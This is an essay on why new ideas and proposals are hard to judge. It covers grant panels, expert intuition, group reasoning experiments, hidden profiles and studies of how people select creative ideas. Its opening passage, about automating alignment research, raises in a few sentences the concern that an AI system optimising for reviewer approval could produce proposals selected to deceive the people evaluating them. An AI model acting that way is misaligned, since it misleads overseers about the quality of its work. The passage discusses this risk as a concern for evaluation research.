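Leike argued that if proposals are no easier to evaluate than to generate, the field is in trouble even without AI, because someone who finds a good proposal will struggle to convince anyone else to use it. Another commenter feared the opposite error, that people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, citing the history of philosophy and cryptography. The commenter guessed that designing the encryption standard AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what makes an encryption system secure.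 An evaluation may therefore look easy because a field has already spent decades learning how to do it.

Leike conceded that people may be better at judging proposals by humans trying to solve the problem than proposals by an AI system trying to get the highest score. Humans make honest mistakes in their proposals, but they seldom select proposals for their ability to deceive.

One commenter tried to put numbers on the danger. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible texts look like promising proposals to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A text drawn at random from the promising ones then has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. More review time would shrink the promising set, perhaps to 2¹⁵⁰ after five years of thought by an expert, but nearly everything left would still be wrong. The figures are invented, and the argument depends on the random draw. Human researchers do not draw at random from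 persuasive texts, and a critic in the thread thought that, under long and well-informed review, doing good work soon becomes easier than faking it. Defenders of the calculation replied that people can trust their own proposals partly because they know how they reached them. (Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it.)

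In the thread, Leike separated a strong version of his claim from a weak one. The strong version, which he thought was probably false, is that people can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. The weak version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He also explained why accepting no bad proposals matters more here than finding every good one. Precision is the share of accepted proposals that are good, and recall is the share of good proposals that the judge accepts. Suppose there are 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are good. A strict judge who accepts five good ones and no bad ones has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. A lenient judge who accepts 90 good ones and 990 bad ones has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 8%. Anyone who plans to act on an accepted proposal is much safer with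 the strict judge, and can make up for the low recall by having the machine write more proposals.

A grant panel cannot request another 10,000 applications, so missing many of the good ones does more harm than it would if more were available. Even an unlimited supply would not make up for bias, because a judge who rejects every proposal that uses an unfamiliar method will reject those in the next batch too.

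### When to trust an expert's intuition

Where no test exists, panels usually rely on the intuition of experienced people. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. In 2009 they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, in which they tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

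"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, as do experienced nurses who sense that a premature baby is developing an infection, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel just as sure of one that has no basis.

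Kahneman and Klein add that an expert can have real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. A biologist on a grant panel may have seen hundreds of experiments succeed or fail, and so have a good sense of whether a method will work. The same biologist has probably had very little feedback on which lines of research turn out to matter twenty years later. The panel may combine the two judgements in one score.

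Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. A panel can confirm its own judgement in a similar way if it refuses to fund an idea and then takes the idea's lack of results as a sign that it was right.

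### Shared criteria and different choices

An organisation may not be able to replace intuition with a list of agreed criteria. In his essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, named five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought that scientists broadly share these criteria, but that two scientists can apply the whole list in good faith and still choose different theories.

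Ideas are hard to judge partly because each criterion, such as simplicity, is imprecise. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work with Copernicus's sun-centred theory as with the earth-centred one, so in that sense his theory was no simpler. But it needed less machinery to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, such as why they sometimes appear to move backwards. The criteria also conflict. Copernicus's theory was simpler in this second sense, but unlike the earth-centred theory, it did not fit the physics of the time, which explained why stones fall.

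Reviewers can agree on every score and still disagree about which proposal is better. Suppose two reviewers both give proposal A 9 for rigour and 5 for scope, and proposal B 6 for rigour and 9 for scope. If the first reviewer gives rigour 60% of the weight, A wins by 7.4 to 7.2. If the second gives it 40%, B wins by 7.8 to 6.6. Averaging their totals would give the same result as weighting the criteria equally, but nothing shows that equal weights are correct.

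Kuhn's essay was partly a reply to critics who had accused him of reducing science to mob psychology. He expected evidence to accumulate as more people worked with a theory, until most of the field agreed. He also thought the early disagreement was useful. If everyone applied one rule, a field would either drop every new theory before anyone had developed it or abandon the old one too soon. A panel with a deadline doesn't get this benefit. Kuhn's problem is probably mildest for weak proposals, which do badly on every criterion, and worst for the few strong ones that compete for the last grant.

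### From a factorisation to a thirty-year policy

These examples run roughly from the easiest to test to the hardest.

1. **A factorisation.** One multiplication settles the matter, and nobody has to trust the person who found the answer.
2. **A working website.** Anyone can click through the pages in a few minutes. The check is incomplete, because visitors try only some of the things that the site might have to do.
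3. **A smartphone.** Buyers can compare screens and cameras in a shop, but a battery that fades after two years takes two years to reveal itself. Buyers also want different things, so there may be no best phone for everyone.
4. **A dietary supplement.** Checking what is in the bottle takes laboratory equipment. Someone who feels better after taking it cannot tell whether the supplement was responsible, and finding out takes a controlled trial with many people.
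5. **Secure software.** An attacker looks for the one case that the tests missed, so a thousand passed tests are weaker evidence than they seem.
6. **A published finding.** Wentworth gives the example of a paper on how the body controls inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or statistical tricks, but may need new experiments to learn whether the result is right.
7. **A research proposal.** There is no result to repeat yet, and the eventual outcome will depend on the team and on luck as well as on the idea.
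8. **A new scientific theory.** Its supporters and opponents may disagree about which observations matter most, and the instruments that could decide between them may not exist.
9. **A thirty-year policy.** A country that changes how it funds pensions gets one trial, which ends after most of the people who chose the policy have retired. Recessions, wars and later governments all affect the outcome, and nobody can observe the same country without the policy. Even with thirty years of results in front of them, citizens may disagree about whether the policy was a good one.

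## Laboratory groups facing a question with a known answer

Arithmetic and logic problems are almost as easy to check as a factorisation, so a group that hears the right answer ought to adopt it. Psychologists have tested whether groups do so for decades.

### How a right answer spreads

The Wason selection task is a puzzle with four cards, which show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it.

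Moshman and Geil (1998) compared people who worked on this task alone with people who discussed it in small groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, report that 10% to 20% of people solved it alone and 70% to 80% solved it in groups.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent much of his career studying when groups manage this. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions that make an answer demonstrable:

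1. The members agree on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic, in which the problem has an answer.
2. They have enough information to find the answer.
3. Members with the wrong answer know enough to recognise the right one when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

How easily a correct answer can be demonstrated therefore depends on the people as well as the problem. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), business researcher Nate Meikle points out that team members may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the answer right.

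When an answer can easily be shown to be right, groups tend to follow a pattern called "truth wins", in which one member with the right answer is enough to convince the rest. When this is harder, as with questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, they often follow "truth-supported wins", in which at least two members need to have the right answer. If each of five people has a 15% chance of solving a puzzle alone, the chance that at least one solves it is 56%, but the chance that at least two do is only 16%. Moshman and Geil's groups did far better than truth-supported wins would predict, and probably also found the answer in some cases where no member had arrived with it.

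*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately on a harder kind of problem, working out a hidden rule. The groups matched the second-best individual at finding correct rules, as one would expect if a correct member usually needs another member's support. They matched the best individual at avoiding implausible rules, so they were somewhat better at rejecting errors than at recognising a correct rule.

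### Arguments and confidence

A group may adopt the right answer only because the member who has it sounds the surest. To test this, Trouche and colleagues gave people online the following problem: Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, since they aren't told whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her.

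Each participant then read a short argument against their own answer, adapted from one by another participant. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of those could explain why. None of the 19 people with the right answer switched to the wrong one. The printed arguments had no tone of voice and included no claim to expertise, and people who were very confident in the wrong answer were about as likely to abandon it as those who were less confident. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer held, it misled only one of 26 people who had answered correctly, so the argument's wording alone doesn't explain why people changed their minds.

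Trouche and colleagues also gave the original puzzle to students in Switzerland, who tried it alone and then in groups. In 11 of the 22 groups analysed, at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In five of these groups, a single member persuaded others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had not solved it alone.

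The researchers left out one group that failed even though a member had the right answer. Its members understood the logic, but argued that some people, such as widowers, might be neither "married" nor "not married". They had not agreed on the system of concepts, so demonstrating the answer did not settle the question.

In other experiments, confidence mattered more. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), who had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that one reason for such failures is that the only person with the right answer may lack the confidence to mention it. Some of these people may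 have guessed correctly from a list of options and had no argument to offer, but the rest of the group cannot tell a lucky guess from real understanding if the person stays silent.

### When each member knows only part of the answer

So far, every member of a group has had all the facts. Psychologists call a problem a "hidden profile" when members hold different facts and can identify the best option only by combining them. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) gives an example with two job candidates, which works equally well with two research proposals. Proposal A has six strengths and three weaknesses, proposal B has three strengths and six weaknesses, and all of these count equally. The numbers in the table label the facts that each panel member knows.

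| | Strengths of A | Weaknesses of A | Strengths of B | Weaknesses of B | Better proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | B |
| Emil | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 | B |
| Farah | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 6 | A |

Everyone in the group knows A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but the facts that favour A are scattered among the members. A vote would choose B unanimously, and weighting the votes by confidence would not help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows this with a similar example about jurors. The agreement makes the wrong choice look safe, as shared errors do in the models of scoring.

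Stasser and Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of students to choose a student president from written descriptions of the candidates. When every member had all the facts, most groups picked the best candidate. When the facts in his favour were divided among the members, groups mostly chose a worse candidate whom many members had preferred from the start, even though they could have identified the best candidate by sharing what they knew.

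Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports their finding that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to choose the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Sharika and colleagues also ran their own hidden-profile experiment, in which groups had up to 15 minutes to choose among three candidates for a university post. They told participants that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, but only 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly.

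#### Why groups miss the hidden option

In the example, Emil and Farah know eight facts that Dina does not, and all eight favour A. If she weighs every fact equally, any three of them are enough to make her prefer A. So why would she not learn three?

One reason is that more people can bring up a shared fact. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Dina would then hear three or more of the eight facts in only 45% of discussions. Fiedler and colleagues add that people find it rewarding to mention facts that others already know.

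Groups may also stop discussing too soon. If Dina's panel begins by asking which proposal everyone prefers, the members discover that they all prefer B, so they have little reason to continue. A group that starts by listing facts may notice that its members have read different things.

Poor memory adds to the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that paid participants for good decisions and gave them all the same preferences, so that nobody gained by withholding facts. Most groups still chose an inferior option, mainly because members misremembered what they had read. Emil or Farah can remind Dina if she forgets one of B's strengths, but not if she forgets one of A's, because nobody else knows it.

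Many people fail to recognise the best option even when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals part of the information about some job candidates, then a written record of a discussion that contained all of it. Participants worked alone, so no group could hurry them or distract them with shared facts. Most of those whose initial information was misleading still failed to identify the best candidate. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt attribute this to people giving less weight to facts that contradict their existing preference.

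If Dina counts each new fact at half weight, she needs five of the eight to change her mind. At less than a quarter weight, even all eight are not enough. Judges who start with the same preference will share this bias.

Repetition can have a similar effect without any prior preference. Fiedler and colleagues had people listen alone to a recording about four applicants for a shared flat. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones. Another had only three of each, but the recording repeated the good ones, so listeners heard good points seven times in all. The repetition biased listeners' ratings, even when the researchers had warned them to ignore it. If three panel members make the same point, it may therefore count for more than it should, even though everyone knows it is the same point.

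These causes need different remedies. *Process gains in group decision making* concludes that groups suffer more from pooling too few facts overall than from favouring the shared ones, and that individual members' limits remain even when the group process works well. A longer meeting or a written list of facts could help groups pool and remember information, but would do less for members who read the whole list and discount half of it.

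### Refusing an answer that is easy to check

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

Trouche and colleagues gave this problem and two similar ones to 42 students in Paris. In 40 cases, a student who had answered wrongly read another person's argument for the right answer, and in 22 of those cases the student kept the wrong answer. These students could have checked the answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding two numbers. But they could not ask questions, and group members who are wrong accept the right answer much more often when someone can answer their objections.

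In *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions* (2023), Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tried more persistently to correct the mistake. Over a long series of experiments, they found that many people stick with the answer of 10 cents even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicts it. Carelessness may explain some of this, but the result suggests that an intuitive answer can survive a lot of prompting to think again.

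Trouche and colleagues gave another problem to groups of ten-year-olds in French schools. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector has gained €20, but many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for more than its last selling price feels like a loss. In 13 groups, at least one child had worked out the right answer and could justify it, but only eight of those groups adopted it. On two other arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which a child had the right answer adopted it.

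The researchers suggest that a child who could show why €20 was right still found it hard to explain why €10 was wrong. They cite an earlier experiment in which the share of undergraduates giving the intuitive wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the second purchase was a different object. People with a good idea may likewise need not only to argue for it but also to explain why the usual view is tempting.

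### The Monty Hall dispute

In 1990, Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's question about a game show. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the other two. The contestant, who wants the car, picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the last door. Vos Savant said that switching wins two times in three. Thousands of readers wrote in, including many with doctorates, and most of them told her she was wrong. They typically argued that with two doors left, each must have an even chance.

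The puzzle became known as the Monty Hall problem, after the host of a similar show. In 300 games, the contestant first picks the door with the car about 100 times, and switching loses those games. In the other 200 or so, the contestant first picks a door with a goat and the host reveals the other goat, so the car is behind the last door and switching wins.

The critics' one reasonable complaint was that the published question did not say that the host always opens a door with a goat and always offers the switch. If the host made the offer only to contestants who had picked the car, anyone who followed vos Savant's advice to switch would lose. But many critics accepted her reading of the rules and still insisted that switching and staying were equally likely to win.

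Two people could settle that disagreement in an afternoon by playing the game with three cups and a coin. If switching won only half the time, a player who switched in 100 games would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 67 or more. Vos Savant invited school classes to try the game, and their results supported her. The mathematician Paul Erdős also rejected the answer when his friend Andrew Vázsonyi explained it, and by Vázsonyi's account accepted it only after seeing a computer simulation.

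These critics rejected a correct answer despite their mathematical training, which may have made some of them more confident in their mistake. They often changed their minds because of a test whose result they could accept before they understood the explanation. A reviewer who finds a proposal's reasoning unconvincing can seldom run a similar test.

### From puzzles to proposals

The eightfold difference that Lu and colleagues found does not measure how often real panels miss the best option. Experimenters construct hidden profiles so that members initially prefer the wrong option. On a real panel, the facts that only one member knows may just as well support the option that everyone already prefers, in which case ignoring them does no harm. Nobody knows how common hidden profiles are outside the laboratory, because finding one would require a record of everything that each member knew.

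Real panels may well find it harder than laboratory groups to pool what they know. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups shared more information when the task had a demonstrable answer, when the discussion was structured and when members cooperated. A panel comparing research proposals has no demonstrable answer, though it can still structure its discussion.

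Panel members must also decide whether to believe a fact that only one colleague reports. In *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion* (1996), groups of four discussed an issue, and some could obtain written summaries of the facts. Whether members accepted an unfamiliar fact depended partly on whether anyone could show it was real, although the effect varied with how familiar the topic was. A reviewer who remembers hearing that a method failed in another laboratory may have nothing in writing to show the panel.

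The favourable results have limits too. Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments had the best chance of outweighing confidence. Their experiments show that people can recognise a good argument, but not how often they do so when the argument is long or depends on specialist knowledge. For some probability problems, Stanovich and West (1999) found that arguments for the textbook answer persuaded people no better than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues point out that experts had argued for years over the right answers to these problems.

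Discussion can even make a group less accurate. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave 13-year-olds a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed. (Two children on a roundabout have the same angular speed, but the one nearer the edge travels faster.) More of the 13-year-olds gave the wrong answer after discussing the problem than before. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, given the physics they knew, they may have had better arguments for the wrong answer. A longer discussion could likewise strengthen reviewers' case for rejecting an unfamiliar theory.

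## Experiments on judging new and creative ideas

A question such as how to improve a school has no answer that someone could demonstrate to be right, so psychologists who study how people judge creative ideas usually ask raters to score each idea. Most researchers call an idea creative if it is original and either useful or at least feasible, meaning that someone could carry it out.

Much of this research grew out of brainstorming, which the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised in the 1950s. Osborn told people to produce as many ideas as they could and criticise them later, because he expected a longer list to contain more good ideas. Experiments have mostly supported that expectation. He also expected people to pick out the good ideas afterwards, but researchers hardly tested this until the 2000s.

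### Choosing from a brainstorm

In *From Quantity to Quality*, Rietzschel (2005) tested both expectations in experiments at the University of Amsterdam. He published the experiments described here with his supervisors, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, in two articles, in 2006 and 2010.

In the first experiment, 138 students in groups of three thought of ways to improve teaching in the psychology department and then chose the best ones. Some groups worked together, while in others the members worked alone in separate rooms and Rietzschel pooled their lists. A trained rater, who did not know how each group had worked, scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility. Using hypnosis to improve students' concentration counted as highly original, and teaching in smaller groups as highly unoriginal.

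Groups whose members worked alone produced 57 different ideas on average, compared with 27 for groups that worked together. They averaged 13 good ideas (above average in both originality and feasibility), compared with four. But their favourite ideas were no better. Across all the groups, the number of good ideas on a group's list was almost unrelated to the originality of its favourites (a correlation of 0.02).

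Rietzschel compared the scores of the chosen ideas with the average score of all the ideas available, and found no significant difference in overall quality. In this sense the choices were no better than chance, since picking at random would also give the average score in the long run. A student who recognises original ideas and wants them should choose ideas that are more original than the average. The students seemed unaware of any problem. On a scale from 1 to 9, groups that worked together rated their satisfaction with the chosen ideas at 7.4, and those whose members worked alone rated it at 6.6.

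Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Rietzschel reports that Putman and Paulus (2003) found that groups chose more original ideas if their members had brainstormed alone, while Faure (2004) found no such advantage. In Putman and Paulus's experiment, the five ideas a group chose scored 60% to 70% as high as the five best it could have chosen. This measure slightly understates how well the groups chose, because rating errors lifted some ideas into the top five, as in the optimizer's curse.

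The students may have chosen poorly because they did not know which qualities mattered. Rietzschel gave 30 other students lists of ideas from the first experiment and told half of them to choose for originality and feasibility, but that half chose no better than the other. People may also overlook good ideas on a long list. In a further experiment, 55 students wrote down ideas alone for 15 minutes and then chose one. Before choosing, some had to mark every idea that deserved further thought, and others had to cross out every idea that did not. Crossing out left students with ten ideas to consider, compared with six for marking, but it did not improve their choices.

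These experiments were small, so their failure to find any skill is weaker evidence than it sounds. In one of them, ten of the 55 students both marked promising ideas and knew the criteria. The ideas they chose had an average originality of 2.80, compared with 2.19 for everything they had written. The difference may be luck, but ten people are too few to rule out a real improvement.

### What people mean by the best idea

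Rietzschel's next experiment explains much of the poor performance. He gave 85 students the same 50 ideas for improving the teaching of psychology, and asked half to choose the four best and the other half the four most creative.

| Average score, from 1 to 5 | All 50 ideas | Chosen as best | Chosen as most creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 2.18 | 1.96 | 2.78 |
| Feasibility | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
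| Students' satisfaction with their choice | – | 4.27 | 3.76 |

Students who looked for the best ideas did worse than chance at picking original ones, although the students as a group could tell which ideas were original. All the students also rated the 50 ideas, and their average ratings correlated closely with those of trained raters (0.87 for originality and 0.82 for feasibility). The more a student tried to pick the best ideas, the more they favoured ideas that were feasible or that they wanted to see put into practice, and the less they favoured original ones.

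Asking students to choose creative ideas changed their choices but left them less satisfied with what they had chosen. Those who had rated all the ideas beforehand chose less feasible ones (2.73, compared with 3.13 for students who looked for the best). The 2010 article also reports that the chosen ideas were rated less effective.

Half of the students had to rate every idea before choosing, which made it hard to skip any. This did not significantly improve the originality of their choices, so careless reading is probably not the main reason people overlook original ideas. The result is weak evidence about judges who face hundreds of long proposals, since these students had 15 minutes for 50 short suggestions.

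In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe later tried to get students to produce more creative ideas instead of a larger number of them. The students' ideas were more creative when the problem was narrower or when they were told to be creative, but the ideas they selected were more creative only when they were told to be creative.

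The experiments are better evidence that people pass over original ideas than that they pass over good ones, because the students who ignored originality may not have been making a mistake. Students who have to attend the lectures may reasonably prefer smaller classes to hypnosis. Video recordings of the first experiment showed many groups discussing their complaints about particular courses and teachers, which suggests that they were trying to solve problems they cared about.

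### Intuition and careful analysis

*People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* (Wronska, 2020) describes a more encouraging result by Zhu and colleagues (2017). Creativity experts had already rated 18 ideas for encouraging people to travel by train. Participants read these ideas and chose the six most creative. Zhu and colleagues explained that a creative idea had to be original and useful. They asked half of the participants to choose intuitively and the other half to analyse the ideas carefully.

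The intuitive choosers picked ideas that were more creative and original than the average of the 18. The careful choosers did no better than average on either measure. Both groups chose ideas that were more useful than average. The results were the same in a second experiment that reversed the order of rating and choosing.

Wronska points out that neither experiment had a control group of people who chose in their usual way, so intuition may have helped or careful analysis may have done harm. Rietzschel's results somewhat support the second possibility, because his students chose ideas well above average in originality when he asked for creative ones without telling them how to choose. But the two teams used different ideas and raters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

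Kahneman and Klein would trust intuition only after long practice with clear feedback, and few of Zhu's participants are likely to have had much practice at predicting which transport schemes succeed. But they only had to pick the ideas that experts considered creative. A first impression may be good enough for that, even if it does not show whether people would use a scheme.

### Uncertainty and the bias against creativity

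People may turn down original ideas partly because they dislike the uncertainty that comes with them. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) suspected that few people would admit to this, since nearly everyone claims to value creativity. So they used an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words.

In this test, a participant might press one key for words about creativity (such as "novel") and unpleasant words (such as "vomit"), and another key for words about practicality and pleasant words (such as "rainbow"). The pairings then switch, so that creativity shares a key with the pleasant words. If someone is faster with the first pairing, researchers infer that they have more negative associations with creativity than with practicality.

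In the first experiment, Mueller and colleagues told 28 of the 73 participants that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, to make them feel uncertain. The other 45 heard nothing about a lottery. On the implicit test, the uncertain participants leaned towards practicality (an average score of 0.15), while the others leaned towards creativity (−0.23). When the researchers asked about creativity and practicality directly, the two groups gave similar answers.

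In the second experiment, 140 students wrote essays. Half argued that every problem has only one correct solution, which was meant to make them less tolerant of uncertainty, and the other half argued that every problem has more than one. The students who argued for one solution then showed more implicit bias against creativity. They also gave a lower creativity rating (5.06 out of 7, compared with 5.76) to an idea for a running shoe that adjusts the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot and reduce blisters.

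This does not show that uncertain people reject creative ideas. Both groups rated the shoe well above the middle of the scale, and nobody had to choose between it and anything else. The students rated only one idea, so those who had just argued for a single correct solution may have become stricter about all ideas, including dull ones. Implicit bias also explained little of the difference. When Mueller and colleagues took it into account, the estimated effect of the essay fell from 0.64 to 0.56 points, or by about one-eighth.

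No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the two experiments. Related work found the opposite preference. *The innovation bias* describes four preregistered experiments that tracked participants' hand movements as they chose between an existing product and a newer one, such as a car and a self-driving car. The movements showed a pull towards the newer product in all four.

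These experiments used a different method, so they do not refute Mueller and colleagues. The paper suggests that the results differ because an innovative product has already been shown to be at least partly practical, while a creative idea may still be abstract. If so, people are put off less by novelty than by the lack of proof that an idea is practical, and a working prototype might overcome much of their resistance. Research proposals usually have no prototype, which is one reason to test separately for a novelty penalty in grant review.

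### Underrating the most original ideas

Rietzschel's students largely agreed with trained raters about which ideas were original. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, found that people judge highly original ideas less accurately. The researchers asked 181 undergraduates to imagine managing an advertising agency and to read emails from six teams planning campaigns for a health club or for spring-break holidays. They had written the emails so that two of the final ideas had low originality, two medium and two high, with intended scores of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

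The students' ratings missed the intended score by an average of 1.23 points for the highly original ideas, 0.83 for the medium ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. They mostly rated the highly original ideas too low, but some of this would happen even without prejudice against originality. A student who couldn't judge originality and gave every idea a 3 would miss by 1.5 points at both ends of the scale and by nothing in the middle. The fairest comparison is therefore between the most and least original ideas, where the average errors differ by about a third of a point.

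The intended scores are also a problem. In the emails the paper prints for one "highly original" campaign, the team proposes a discount for members who bring a friend and points towards gift certificates at the health club's shop. Three psychologists had given the highly original ideas an average rating of 4.7, but many gyms already offered deals like these, and one of the fictional team members mentions having used one. Students who thought the campaign ordinary may have judged it more accurately than the psychologists did.

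Licuanan and colleagues also tested whether closer attention would help. When the emails were simple, students who first wrote a short report on the originality of each idea missed the intended scores of highly original ideas by 0.91 points, compared with 1.29 in the other conditions. Adding more people to the conversations and irrelevant messages about timesheets and a staff picnic increased the errors for the holiday campaigns but reduced them for the health club. The researchers thought that students might cope better with clutter when the subject was familiar. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* also links distraction to biased ratings of creativity.

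### Judging one's own ideas

In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, Justin Berg (2016) asked 339 professionals in the circus industry to predict how well new acts would do, then checked their predictions against the responses of 13,248 audience members. People who created acts predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage when judging their own.

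A laboratory experiment suggested that creators do better than managers because they produce ideas as well as judge them, while managers mostly judge. But the circus creators' advantage was weaker among those whose own poor acts had succeeded anyway. Misleading feedback can teach people the wrong lesson, as it did the doctor who spread typhoid while predicting it. Berg's results support putting people who produce similar work on a panel, provided that they do not judge their own.

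*The Creative Endowment Effect* isolates the effect of ownership more directly. Pairs of participants reviewed the same ideas, and the researchers rewarded them for submitting only high-quality ones. Participants submitted more low-quality ideas of their own than of their partner's, even though doing so could cost them money. Telling them about the effect did not remove it, but people who returned to their ideas after several months became more selective.

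Leniency towards one's own ideas mainly produces false positives, which take the place of better ideas when places are limited. But leniency cannot fully explain poor selection, because Rietzschel's students also did no better than chance when choosing from lists that other students had written.

People can also misjudge which of their own ideas is best. In *When Silver Is Gold* (2019), Berg asked people to rank their rough initial ideas before developing them. They tended to rank their most promising idea second. Random error alone would not produce this pattern, because any ranking better than guessing should put the best idea first more often than second. Berg argues that people judge rough ideas too concretely, so they favour one whose details are easy to picture over one with a stronger underlying concept.

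### Songs and download counts

Members of an audience influence one another, so an audience may not be a fairer judge than a handful of raters. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) measured this influence in an experiment called the Music Lab. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often others in their world had downloaded each song.

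All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds, so a song's success did not depend on quality alone. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another, and it ranked 26th among visitors who could not see the download counts. Showing the counts also made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and both effects grew stronger when the website listed the songs in order of downloads.

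Quality still mattered, since the songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. Almost any result was possible for the songs in between. The result resembles an information cascade, except that visitors had no shared right answer to discover and may have enjoyed a song more because others liked it.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) later showed new visitors false download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular. The false popularity became real for most songs, although some of the best ones gradually recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the highly ranked ones disappointed them. A good idea that starts with a bad reputation may therefore recover if people keep trying it. A rejected grant proposal seldom gets this chance, because people can't sample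 the research as easily as a song.

### Ratings as a criterion

Apart from Berg's circus study and the Music Lab, most of these experiments measured one group's opinions against another's. In Rietzschel's first experiment, nearly all the scores came from a single rater. A second rater scored 10% of the ideas, and the two raters' originality scores were within one point of each other about 98% of the time. Most pairs of scores would have been that close anyway, because the ideas' average originality was about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A stricter measure of agreement gave 0.77, which is fairly good.

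Random errors in the ratings probably do not explain why students failed to beat chance. If the students had chosen truly original ideas, the rater would have scored some too low and others too high, but the average score of the chosen ideas would still have been higher than that of the whole list. Random errors would only make this difference harder to detect in a small experiment.

Errors that raters share are more worrying. In 2005, Rietzschel cited making all course books available digitally as an example of an unfeasible idea. Many universities now do something close to this. A student who chose it would have lowered the feasibility score of the group's selection, although the idea only needed better technology and agreements with publishers. Experts in the same field and period will often share assumptions about what is feasible.

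Rietzschel found that people choose different ideas when asked for the "best" ones than when asked for the "most creative" ones, and this holds whatever the ideas are really worth. The claim that people cannot recognise the best ideas depends much more on the raters being right.

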